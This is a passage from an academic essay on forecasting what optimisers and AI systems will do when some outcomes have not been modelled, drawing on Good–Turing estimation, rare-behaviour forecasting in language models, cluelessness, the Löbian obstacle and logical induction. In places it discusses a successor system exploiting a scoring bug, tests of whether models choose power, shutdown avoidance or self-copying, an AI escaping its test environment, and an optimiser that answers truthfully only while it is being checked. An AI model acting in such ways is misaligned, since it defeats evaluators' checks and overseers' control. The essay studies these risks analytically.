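One could defend the participants by saying they trusted the researchers to list the main causes. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, examined this possibility alongside two others: that missing causes don't come to mind, and that the boundaries between branches are ambiguous. A forecaster who writes her own list has no outside authority to trust, but she is just as likely to forget causes that aren't on it.

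The opposite error occurs when a rare danger is easy to imagine. In another study that Slovic and colleagues described, people estimated how many Americans died each year from 41 causes. Botulism killed about two, but the typical estimate was 183. Someone who reads a vivid story about an AI may therefore give that story too much probability and still give too little to everything she hasn't imagined, so adding scenarios to the list doesn't necessarily correct the forecast.

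When physicists measure a constant, they report a range meant to allow for possible mistakes, including some they can only guess at. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared historical values with later, more accurate measurements and found that the reported uncertainties were consistently too small. According to a summary on the blog Overcoming Bias, 7 per cent of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98 per cent ranges, when only 2 per cent should have. In seven other sets of estimates, the share ranged from 7 to 57 per cent, with a median of 14.

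Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, made a much larger comparison, of 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. He divided the difference between pairs of measurements of the same quantity by their combined uncertainty. If the errors followed the normal bell curve, the result would exceed five in about one case in 1.7 million. For physical constants, it exceeded five in 7.8 per cent of cases.

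His example of an unforeseen cause comes from a large particle collider that physicists used to measure the mass of the Z boson. Electric current leaked from a local train line and flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe, which caused variations in the machine's magnetic field. Nobody considered the railway for five years, until better monitoring revealed the variations and the physicists traced them to the current. An error bar that covered only the causes they had listed would have left out this effect.

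Bailey found that large errors are far more common than people expect, but that their frequency falls off in a regular way as their size increases. This is some of the best evidence for the catch-all, because a physicist can use the record of past surprises to decide how far to widen her error bars without guessing what the next surprise will be. But she has thousands of earlier measurements to learn from, and the quantity she is measuring has no goals. To use the same approach with an optimiser, a forecaster needs a record of the optimiser's earlier surprises.

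### Estimating the chance of something new

If she has such a record, a simple statistical method can give a number for the catch-all. It goes back to the wartime codebreakers Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose a laboratory runs an AI system 200 times on the same task and sorts its solutions into kinds. Six kinds each appeared exactly once, and every other kind appeared at least twice. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run will show a new kind is

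number of kinds seen exactly once / number of runs = 6 / 200 = 3%

To see why this works, suppose one of the 200 runs is set aside at random. Its solution would be new to someone who had seen the other 199 only if none of them produced a solution of the same kind. Six of the 200 runs meet that condition, so the chance is 3 per cent. If the next run is like the others, it should have about the same chance of being new.

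The estimate is attractive because the forecaster doesn't need to know what the unseen solutions are, or how many exist. But it depends on how she sorts the ones she has seen. If she treated every difference in wording or timing as a new kind, all 200 solutions might be unique, and the estimate would be 100 per cent. If she recognised only "success" and "failure", it would probably be zero. She has to choose categories that matter for her decision, and she again faces Sempere's problem of events on the boundary between categories. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful a new kind would be.

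Its most important assumption is that each kind of solution is as likely to turn up in the next run as in earlier ones. This fails when a more capable optimiser takes over. Suppose the scoring program contains a bug that the first system exploits in one run out of 100,000. There is only about a 0.2 per cent chance that it will do so in 200 runs, so the laboratory will almost certainly miss the bug. Missing it hardly matters for the first system, because the bug adds only 0.001 percentage points to the chance of a new kind of solution. But if a successor notices the bug in 60 per cent of its runs and exploits it whenever it does, the chance that its next solution is of a new kind will be at least 60 per cent, even though the estimate of 3 per cent was accurate for the first system.

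The forecaster could also give unmodelled outcomes too much probability. A stronger system might find the best of the known solutions every time and never produce anything new. She can't tell which will happen from the 200 runs alone, because they don't show whether better solutions exist outside her categories.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Companies that release language models face a related problem. A company may test a model on a few thousand queries and then let the public send it billions, so behaviour that never appeared in testing may appear after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from the smaller test.

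A model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that produced a harmless answer once might still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. This chance, called the query's elicitation probability, gives more information about the query than a single answer does. A few unusual queries have much higher elicitation probabilities than the rest, and a larger set of queries is likely to include some with even higher probabilities.

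The researchers found that these extremes grow in a regular way. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries typically has a one in a million chance of producing the harmful answer, or 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds. If the pattern continues, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion at each tenfold increase:

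| Number of queries | Chance for the worst query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, one in a million |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, one in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, about one in 460 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, about one in 60 |

The researchers transformed the probabilities so that this pattern became a straight line, fitted the line to the ten highest values in the test, and extended it. The justification comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and they used the Gumbel distribution.

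The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance they had a model generate 100,000 queries, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude and the base models from which Anthropic had developed them. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they give false reassurance. The forecast was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of focusing on the highest values.

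The probabilities involved range over many orders of magnitude, so a margin of a factor of ten is small by comparison. It would still be too wide for some decisions. A company might release a model with a one in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm but hold back one with a one in 10,000 chance.

Jones and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to gain power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the instructions that set up the model as, for instance, a medical or sales assistant. Their forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was wrong by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test had made the bad choice more likely than not. The average errors in those cases were 0.14 and 0.18. Jones and colleagues noted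 that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions might not match its behaviour in more open-ended situations.

Like Good–Turing, the method assumes that the queries in testing and in later use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied larger numbers of queries, but not different kinds. They acknowledged that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may find new uses for it once they learn what it can do. They expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but the largest increase they tested was a factor of 1,000. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million, and they had no way to check a forecast over that range.

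The method also requires the researchers to name the behaviour first. They could estimate the chance of an answer about a particular chemical because they had decided to look for it. The method therefore works well for outcomes that are on the list but have not yet occurred. The Good–Turing estimate covers kinds of solution that nobody has named, but it gives no information about any particular one.

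Jones and colleagues also mention searching for the bad behaviour deliberately, by optimising the queries or retraining the model to produce it. This can reveal failures that random testing would miss, but it can also find failures too rare to matter, or miss important ones by searching in the wrong place. And when the system under test is more capable than the people and programs searching it, their failure to find a solution is weaker evidence that the system won't find one.

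A defender of the catch-all could try to measure how much the distribution changes from one system to the next. She might make a Good–Turing estimate from the laboratory's runs of an old model, then count how often its successor produced a new kind of solution. If the estimate was 3 per cent and the true rate was 12, she could multiply her next estimate by four. With several generations of models, she could see how much this correction varies. This would be a better basis for a number than intuition, and would probably lead her to reserve more probability than most people do. But she would have to assume that the next gain in ability will expose new solutions at about the same rate as earlier gains did, and her data would contain no evidence of a bug that no earlier model could find.

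## The view that unmodelled outcomes cannot be given a definite weight

Opponents of the catch-all don't think a corrected estimate can close this gap. On their view, a forecaster who reserves 12 per cent for unlisted outcomes has no better reason for that figure than for 3 per cent or 30. Even if she knew the right probability, she would have trouble choosing between plans, because she would also need to know how good or bad the unlisted outcomes would be, and she doesn't know what they are.

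### Unawareness and uncertainty

In the 1920s, Australia had a serious problem with prickly pear, an invasive cactus. In *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson imagine a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth that might eat it. Whether the moth will eat the cactus is a matter of ordinary uncertainty, because she can put a probability on it. But she is unaware that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself, so she gives that possibility no probability at all. The real moth did eradicate the cactus, but some other imported pest controls in Australia ended badly.

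Steele and Stefánsson count someone as aware of a possibility only if she could take it into account in her decision without further evidence or reflection. People can therefore be unaware of a possibility because they lack the necessary knowledge or merely because they have forgotten it. The people who chose hydropower over coal when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904 did not consider that burning coal would warm the climate, which few people knew until the 1970s. The chess organiser who overlooks a bribed referee knows what a bribe is, so she could correct her list of possibilities by thinking for longer or asking a colleague, which would not have helped the Icelanders. An optimiser that uses facts unknown to the forecaster puts her in the Icelanders' position.

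Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) started from Donald Rumsfeld's remarks about known and unknown unknowns and argued that people can't make probability judgements about possibilities they have never imagined. This is true of each such possibility individually, but a supporter of the catch-all can answer that she is judging them all together, as "something I haven't thought of".

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this description always makes sense. If it means every way the world might be that is not on the organiser's list, she would have to grasp the full set of possibilities to subtract her own. They accept a more modest catch-all, which stands for whatever she thinks she may have left out of her reasoning. The difficulty is also smaller when the question is narrow, because she can understand a category such as "ways of getting an engine's moves to a player" without knowing everything in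 it.

### When a new possibility turns up

Bayes' rule doesn't tell a forecaster what to do when she thinks of a new hypothesis. The economists Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for this, which they called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are two old possibilities that can't both be true, the ratio between their probabilities should stay the same:

P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

P is her probability before the discovery and P⁺ is her probability after it. The organiser's original forecast was 50 per cent for an earpiece, 30 for signals from the audience and 20 for a phone. A colleague then mentions the referee, and she gives this explanation 20 per cent. Under the rule, her other figures fall to 40, 24 and 16 per cent, which are still in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. The rule doesn't determine how much she should give the referee, so it can't determine how much she should have reserved beforehand.

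The rule is plausible when the new possibility competes with the old ones without affecting which of them is more likely, but it fails when the new possibility changes what the existing evidence supports. In one of Steele and Stefánsson's counterexamples, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He concludes that they are having an affair rather than being just good friends. Then someone suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. Under Reverse Bayesianism, he would keep the same ratio of the probability of an affair to that of friendship. But he suspected an affair because of the visit, which a party would also explain, so the ratio should fall.

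Special relativity is a similar case from science. Nineteenth-century physicists had not thought of it, and when Einstein proposed it, it gave physicists reason to revise their relative confidence in two older claims: that the measured speed of light depends on the observer's motion, and that it doesn't. A defender of the rule could say that relativity changed the meaning of these claims, so physicists were no longer comparing the same two. Steele and Stefánsson reject this defence as ad hoc, and it would also make the rule much less useful.

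They argue that the rule can fail even when the discovery only divides old possibilities more finely. Suppose the organiser realises for the first time that it matters whether the hall blocks radio signals. This adds no new way to cheat. But if she remembers that calls always drop inside the building, she should now think an earpiece less likely relative to a phone, which can run a chess engine without a signal.

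Such failures are likely in forecasts about optimisers, because one unexpected method is often evidence about others. When the organiser thinks of the referee, she may notice that she has concentrated on gadgets and neglected accomplices. She should then take the friend in the audience more seriously relative to the earpiece. If she kept the old ratios, she would add the referee to her list without correcting her neglect of other accomplices.

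A forecaster can't predict which new possibility she will discover, but people do learn to recognise situations in which they are likely to discover something. Steele and Stefánsson argue that she can allow for this without departing very far from standard Bayesian reasoning. Unawareness alone therefore doesn't show that she cannot give unmodelled outcomes a definite weight.

### DiGiovanni's argument for suspending judgement

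Anthony DiGiovanni tried to establish this for one kind of decision in a series of posts in 2025. He was writing for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can, and in particular for those who give weight to all beings, however distant in space or time. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, reduced the argument to three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another because of its overall consequences, a person needs some reason to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would value it more highly.
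2. If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such reason in favour of either action, and no reason to think them equally good.
3. Everyone's understanding of the consequences for all beings is that coarse.

He concludes that concern for all beings gives nobody a justified preference for any action over any other.

The model behind the second premise starts with the hypotheses the person is aware of and adds the catch-all. Each hypothesis covers many possible worlds. For example, "the new system cuts costs" includes worlds where it finds shorter routes and worlds where it cheats the drivers. She therefore considers various ways of filling in the details, each with its own value. Because she can't say how likely each version is, she uses a set of probability distributions where a standard forecaster would use one. Each distribution gives an expected value for each plan.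 She prefers plan A to plan B if A does better under every distribution in the set, and suspends judgement if A does better under some and B under others.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons why a forecaster can't narrow the set much. She can infer little about the possibilities she doesn't know from the ones she does. The ones she knows are also a biased sample, because people may be more likely to think of hypotheses that interest them. If all the dangers she has thought of involve computers, this may reflect her training more than the actual dangers.

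### Two plans in numbers

Suppose the manager of the courier firm is choosing between two new route planners, both more capable than her staff. On the outcomes she has modelled, plan A is better than plan B by £4,000 a week. On the catch-all, she can't say more than that the average difference is somewhere between £30,000 a week in B's favour and £30,000 a week in A's. For simplicity, the catch-all has the same probability under both plans. If that probability is c, A's advantage in thousands of pounds a week is

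(1 − c) × 4 + c × v

where v can be anything from −30 to +30.

| Probability of the catch-all | Modelled outcomes | Catch-all | A's total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +3.2 | −6 to +6 | −2.8 to +9.2 |
| 5% | +3.8 | −1.5 to +1.5 | +2.3 to +5.3 |

With 20 per cent on the catch-all, the total may favour either plan, so there is no verdict. With 5 per cent, the total favours A for every value of v in its range. The dividing line is 4/34, or about 11.8 per cent, so the manager doesn't need an exact probability if she has good reason to put it below that. If she can say only that it lies between 5 and 20 per cent, some of the figures she allows will favour B, and she again has no verdict.

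Suspending judgement differs from thinking the plans equally good. If she thought them equal, a discount of £1,000 a week on plan A would make her prefer it. But at 20 per cent, A's total advantage with the discount still ranges from −1.8 to +10.2, so she still suspends judgement.

Uncertainty that affects both plans equally doesn't matter here. Suppose the two planners use the same map, and an error in it could cost the firm up to £30,000 a week whichever planner she buys. Her estimate for each plan would cover a wide range, and the two ranges would overlap. But the error would affect both plans by the same amount, so A would keep its lead. She has to compare the plans under one distribution at a time instead of comparing their separate ranges.

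### One number or a range

The standard Bayesian view is that a rational person has a single probability for every proposition she considers. Defenders of imprecise probabilities think a set of distributions can describe her beliefs better. When a coin has landed heads in about half of 10,000 tosses, a probability of 0.5 has strong support. The manager has no comparable support for any single value of v. At 20 per cent, plan A would win by £3,200 a week if she chose zero but lose by £800 if she chose −20.

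The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think unawareness adds nothing fundamentally new to this problem, because a person unaware of some outcomes simply lacks information, as she does under ordinary uncertainty. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty she can at least specify the outcomes she is trading off. Other defenders of precision think people resist precise weights because they are uncomfortable naming a number. DiGiovanni answers that any such number would be arbitrary, because the person has no reason to prefer it to many others.

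The ends of a range can be arbitrary too. At 20 per cent, plan A wins if v can't be below −16, so a manager who had set the lower end at −15 would have chosen A. A defender of ranges can reply that giving a rough boundary is still more honest than giving a single number, which is fair when every reasonable boundary leads to the same verdict. When reasonable boundaries lead to different verdicts, suspending judgement depends on an unsupported number, just as choosing A would.

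The economist G. L. S. Shackle rated each hypothesis in such cases by how surprised he would be if it came true, rather than by its probability. These ratings don't have to add up to one, so adding a new hypothesis doesn't require changing the others.

The money pump is a more technical argument for having a definite preference. Suppose the manager owns plan A and agrees to swap it for plan B because she can't rank the two. She is then offered A again, but at £1,000 a week more than before. She still can't rank it against B, because at 20 per cent A's advantage now runs from −3.8 to +8.2. If she swaps again, she ends up back with A and pays more for it. DiGiovanni replies that the argument assumes her choice at each stage should depend only on the options still ahead of her. If she remembers that she gave up the cheaper version of A, she can refuse the second swap. Her attitude therefore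 need not cost her money, but she has to keep track of her past choices, which someone with a complete ranking doesn't need to do.

### Whether unknown effects cancel

A simpler way to choose a plan is to treat the unknown effects as equally likely to help or harm each one. They then contribute nothing on average, so the manager can decide on the modelled outcomes alone. DiGiovanni attributes an argument of this kind to MacAskill. Ord and colleagues reasoned the same way about dropping a pencil.

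DiGiovanni objects that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects doesn't show that they balance exactly. He adds that a new discovery would upset the balance. If the manager learned that planner A had found a way to overwork the drivers without breaking any rule, that would also be evidence about its other effects, and she would no longer have reason to treat them as neutral.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because a forecaster who starts with an average of zero can change it when she learns something, like any other estimate. DiGiovanni's case depends on her having no good way to decide how far to change it. In the pencil example, there is no evidence about unknown effects in either direction, so symmetry is a reasonable assumption. The manager, however, has evidence in both directions, since a better planner might find savings nobody imagined and might also find ways of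 saving money that harm people. She has no reason to think these possibilities are equally important, so her ignorance doesn't justify an average of exactly zero.

### Best guesses and forced choices

DiGiovanni argues that nobody has direct evidence that intuitions about consequences for all beings tend to be right. This is his reply to the objection that even a poor best guess is slightly better than chance, and that this is enough to decide on. Success at near-term forecasting is weak evidence for these intuitions, but the biases in how people discover hypotheses are evidence against them, and he thinks it is unclear how to weigh the two.

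*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, an essay replying to DiGiovanni, distinguishes difficult questions from questions on which nobody can form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they investigate. Examples of difficult questions don't show that any question is of the second kind. The essay calls it "wildly premature" to close off inquiry. DiGiovanni's argument concerns what people can justify with their present understanding, so it doesn't strictly rule out a better judgement later. But his conclusion applies to every action, including more research on the question, so concern for all beings would give nobody a reason to do that research.

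Another response, *A case for ignoring unawareness*, recommends giving more weight to simple, robust arguments and setting unawareness aside. DiGiovanni's general answer to such rules is that a person needs some reason to think the rule picks out actions with better consequences. Nobody can check this against results for effects on the far future, but the manager could check whether simple arguments had predicted the effects of earlier planners.

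She also has to choose, even if she chooses to keep the old planner. Some critics infer from this that no two options are ever incomparable. DiGiovanni answers that being forced to choose doesn't give her a reason to choose A. She can decide on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion, which his argument doesn't affect. Suspending judgement doesn't settle which rule she should follow when the numbers don't show which option is better.

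A reader commenting on *Cluelessness* proposed acting as if the argument were false. The reader reasoned that if it is true, people can't tell what they should do, and if it is false, they should do what they were going to do anyway, so they lose nothing by carrying on. DiGiovanni points out that if the argument is false, the right course depends on which premise is wrong, so the advice works only for someone who has already decided which one that is. If people may ignore effects they can't judge, they should arguably concentrate on the near term. If they must make a best guess about everything, they should take account of as many strange and distant effects as they can.

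### How much applies to a single system

DiGiovanni doesn't think unawareness undermines everyday decisions. He holds that people can trust their judgement when they understand well how an action leads to its results and have a record of success in similar cases. One critic objected that people are also unaware of many possibilities in simple problems, so it is unclear why only larger problems should leave them clueless. DiGiovanni replied that people become clueless when a comparison starts to depend on arbitrary choices about the missing details. The manager's comparison depends on such choices at 20 per cent but not at 5.

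Some forecasts about a single optimiser meet both of DiGiovanni's conditions, such as the amateur's forecast that Stockfish will beat her. A forecast about a new kind of system in a rich domain may meet neither, because the forecaster may not understand the system's methods and her track record comes from forecasting less capable systems.

Forecasts of whether a single event will happen are the least affected. The question "Will the system get out of its test environment this week?" has only two answers, so the list of outcomes is complete even if the forecaster hasn't thought of most of the ways the system could get out. She may give a single probability or a range, and she can compare it with the result by the end of the week. If she makes many such forecasts, she can learn whether they are better than chance. Nobody can do this for forecasts of effects on all beings over the far future.

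Comparing plans is harder because the manager has to value outcomes she can't describe, but a narrow target limits how much those outcomes can matter. Suppose she counts only the firm's money, and a contract that lets her cancel at short notice reduces the range on the catch-all to £10,000 a week in either direction. If she gives the catch-all a probability of 20 per cent, plan A's advantage is between £1,200 and £5,200 a week, so she can choose plan A.

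If she also cares about the drivers, the people living along the routes and anyone else the planner might affect, the contract no longer justifies that range. DiGiovanni's argument is then stronger, even though the system is the same. It is also stronger if a new version of the planner is much more capable, because the catch-all's probability could rise from 5 to 20 per cent before her records showed it.

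## What can be proved about predicting an agent one cannot simulate

The courier firm's manager can learn only a limited amount about a far more capable planner from her records of earlier ones, so it would help if she could prove something about the new planner before using it. Logicians have studied whether a weaker reasoner can justify beliefs about a stronger one, and other researchers have worked out what an agent's past behaviour implies about its choices in new conditions.

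### Approving a successor

Deep Blue's programmers knew how it searched through possible continuations, but not which moves it would make against Kasparov or how he would reply. According to the Arbital entry *Vingean reflection*, their knowledge of the search justified an abstract belief that the program was trying to win and would reason effectively to that end. Vingean reflection is this kind of reasoning about a system whose exact outputs the reasoner can't predict.

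Such a belief depends on having the right concepts. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gave the example of Edgar Allan Poe, who wrote in 1836 about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. Poe knew about Charles Babbage's calculating machine, in which each step follows necessarily from the last. He concluded that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play by searching a tree of possible moves. Someone who understood Shannon's description could, unlike Poe, have good reason to trust a chess program without knowing its moves.

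In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares considered the harder case of an AI deciding whether to build a more capable successor. By the copying argument, the AI can't predict the successor's actions in detail, so it has to approve the design on more general grounds. In the abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argue that the usual model of a rational agent as an expected utility maximiser doesn't capture this situation, because such an agent already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, including what a successor with a known program would do. They therefore reviewed work on agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors. They doubted that real agents would base all their behaviour on proofs, but considered this the best available model of abstract reasoning.

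In this work the agent may refer to the successor's actions only in general statements. Arbital states the rule as a requirement that the actions should appear only inside quantifiers, which are phrases such as "for every" and "there is". A route planner could use "for every route the successor chooses, it will have proved that the route meets the deadline", but not "on Tuesday the successor will choose the route over the bridge".

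### The Löbian obstacle

A theorem of the logician Martin Löb rules out the simplest way for an agent to approve a successor, which is to trust whatever the successor proves. Let S be a formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof) strong enough for arithmetic. Löb's theorem states that if S can prove "if S proves P, then P is true", then S can prove P.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* covers in the same chapter. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The steps are these:

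1. Suppose that S proves "if S proves P, then P is true".
2. Make a new system, T, by adding "P is false" to the axioms of S.
3. T proves that S does not prove P, because otherwise P would be true.
4. If S does not prove P, then adding "P is false" to S creates no contradiction. T can follow this reasoning too, so T proves that T is consistent.
5. By Gödel's theorem, T must be inconsistent.
6. Adding "P is false" to S creates a contradiction only if S proves P. So S proves P.

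Suppose that a planner acts only when it has proved in S that the action is safe, and that it plans to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. The planner can prove that the successor will take only actions that S proves safe. To conclude that a given action will be safe, it also needs the statement "if S proves this action safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, S can prove that statement only if S can already prove the action safe. The planner would therefore have to prove separately that each action the successor might take is safe, which is the work it built the successor to take over.

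Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wanted agents that would approve very similar agents, generation after generation, like repeating tiles on a floor, hence the title of their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. As the essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains, they found that an agent can prove another reasoner's conclusions trustworthy only if that reasoner uses a strictly weaker system. They named this problem the Löbian obstacle. A planner that uses a system S plus an axiom stating that whatever S proves is true could approve a successor that uses S, but that successor couldn't approve another like itself. With ten such axioms stacked, the planner could approve a line of ten successors, each with a weaker system than the last.

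Looser rules of trust can make an agent rely too much on its successors. Suppose an agent has to make sure that someone presses a button at least once, on any day. It reasons that tomorrow's successor will either press the button or prove that someone will press it later. Since the agent trusts the successor's proofs, it concludes that someone will press the button, and doesn't press it today. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses it. *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* discusses this "procrastination paradox" alongside the opposite problem, the Löbian obstacle, where the agent can't justify even an obviously safe change to itself. According to *a simple model of the loebstacle*, the strongest remedies for the obstacle lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can allow endless delay.

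Another option is to justify trust with extra assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) used HOL4, a program for constructing and checking proofs, to implement a rule that passes from "P is provable" to P. The rule depends on assumptions stronger than the logic it applies to. They extended it to a technique for verifying systems that replace themselves. For this they assumed an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that their existence can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

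The essay that explains this obstacle also argues that it isn't serious, because an agent must already believe its logic is sound to act on its own proofs. On this view, the belief lies outside the logic, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it, and it covers other agents' proofs too. This is a fair account of how people use proofs, since a mathematician can accept a colleague's proof without first proving that mathematics is consistent. But the planner has to decide before the successor has produced any proofs, so it needs to reason from a general statement about all of them. If it adds that statement to S as an axiom, it is using a stronger system, and trusting a successor that uses the same system would require another axiom.

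The obstacle arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the reasoner, so it doesn't depend on a difference in ability. It limits what a reasoner can prove about its equals, and gives little support to the view that prediction fails for more capable systems. Deep Blue's programmers had good reason to expect it to play well, though they had no proof that it would.

### A market in mathematical statements

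A forecaster who can't prove what an agent will do might settle for a probability. But she may be unsure only because she lacks time, like an amateur who has Stockfish's code but can't work through it by hand before the next move. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) call this logical uncertainty, and contrast it with uncertainty about events such as a coin toss that nobody saw. One of their examples is whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is even or odd, which a person can calculate without observing anything new.

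Ordinary probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies, in the logician's sense, that it is. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Garrabrant and colleagues replaced this standard with one that a reasoner with limited time can meet. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50 per cent. Each day a slow process of deduction adds newly proved theorems to a public list. The traders are programs that place orders based on past and present prices. The time they take to compute their strategies may grow from day to day, but no faster than a polynomial in the number of days, such as n²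 or n³.

Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem appears on the list on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10. From then on, it pays 50 cents for each new share and collects $1, so its profit grows without limit. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. The logical induction criterion is that no permitted trader can exploit the market. A logical inductor is any method of setting prices that meets this criterion.

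The main theorem is that a computer program can do this. Roughly, the program combines the traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and searches for prices at which the large trader wouldn't trade. Such prices exist only if the traders respond gradually to small changes in price. For example, the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents" is true at any price below 50 cents, so a share is worth buying, and false at 50 cents or more, so a share is worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price, while one that switched gradually would pass through a price at which it did neither.

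### What follows from the criterion

The most important result for forecasting concerns long computations. Suppose a program always returns 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The first run takes a day, the second ten days, the third a hundred, and so on. If the market kept underpricing the claim that the next run would return one of these values, a trader could buy shares, wait for the run to finish, collect $1 per share and start again. The criterion rules this out, so from some day onwards, the price of the claim about run n must be close to $1 by day n. If this already holds on day 8, the market forecasts with near certainty that run 8 will return 0, 1 or 2, although that run would take ten million days.

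This theorem is the clearest mathematical support for Yudkowsky's view that results are easier to predict than methods. The reasoner can't carry out the computation or say which number will come out, but it has a well-founded belief about the range the output will fall in. The theorem also counts against the strongest version of the claim that prediction breaks down, because it shows that a reasoner can know something about a computation that needs far more resources than it has.

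Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy's trust in Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician who often gave no proofs. Once Hardy had checked enough of Ramanujan's claims, he could reasonably believe later ones that he couldn't prove himself. But the theorem assumes that every claim in the sequence is provable, so it doesn't show that a source with a thousand correct claims will be right about the next one. An optimiser with reason to mislead a forecaster could give true answers only while she was checking them.

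When the traders can find no pattern to exploit, prices settle at the overall frequency. If nobody can predict distant digits of π, a logical inductor will eventually give each one about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7.

Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. If prices are repeatedly close to 80 cents, the share of those statements that are true approaches 80 per cent, provided that the share settles down. It might not settle if, for example, statements come in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single unpredictable digit decides whether each whole batch is true or false. A price of 50 cents is reasonable for every statement, but if only the fourth batch is true, the share of true statements is 90 per cent after four batches and 9 per cent after five. Forecasts about many copies of one AI system may behave similarly, because the copies share the same flaws.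 A thousand correct forecasts about them might provide little more information than one. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a stronger result, that the reasoner's average error tends to zero, for cases where it can find out how earlier forecasts turned out before making the next.

Under the criterion, a logical inductor also comes to trust its later probabilities more than its present ones. For example, it may now give a statement a probability of 60 per cent, but on the assumption that it will give the statement 95 per cent after another year of calculation, it should treat the statement as about 95 per cent likely. This avoids the Löbian obstacle by requiring high probability instead of proof. But the later reasoner is the same algorithm with more time and a longer list of theorems, so the result doesn't establish whether a forecaster should trust a different optimiser, which may have a different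 target.

This work also gives some support to the catch-all. If the axioms can neither prove nor refute a statement, a logical inductor's probability for it never settles at zero or one, although it may settle very near zero if the statement is complicated. A reasoner can therefore reserve some probability for hypotheses it has not yet examined and still meet a precise criterion. But two logical inductors can settle on different probabilities for the same statement, and the criterion doesn't favour either. People who deny that unmodelled outcomes have a definite probability can accept all of these results.

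### Why the guarantees don't help with an early forecast

These results all show that prices will be close to the right values after some day N, but they put no limit on how late N may be. A forecaster who consulted a logical inductor on day 30 could not tell whether day 30 came before or after N.

A logical inductor would still meet the logical induction criterion if its prices for the first million days were replaced with random numbers, because no trader can make an unlimited profit in a finite number of days. The criterion therefore places no restriction on any single forecast. A forecast about the first system of a new kind is an early forecast, so the theorems don't guarantee that it will be any good.

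Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledged that their algorithm has poor bounds on its convergence speed, uses resources inefficiently, and has no way to select the questions worth working on. They called it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It is useful to a forecaster as a proof that justified beliefs about longer computations are possible. It isn't evidence for or against the view that trends and hard limits are enough, since a forecaster can extend a measured trend without a theory of logical uncertainty.

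### Two models that fit the same record

A forecaster who can't wait for the long run may still have a detailed record of a system's past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt of Google DeepMind worked out how much she can infer from that record about the system's choices in new conditions.

They assumed that the AI behaves as if it has a world model, a set of causes and effects that it uses to work out the results of each decision. It chooses the decision that scores highest on its target according to this model, and the record includes its score on that target. They call the AI grounded in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision there. A forecaster can predict a grounded AI's choices in that environment because she can calculate the best decision from the same data.

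For a new environment, they defined two levels of predictability. An AI is weakly predictable if the forecaster can rule out at least one decision for any world model the AI might have that fits the record. It is strongly predictable if she can rule out all but one. Weak predictability may be enough for safety if she can rule out the dangerous decision.

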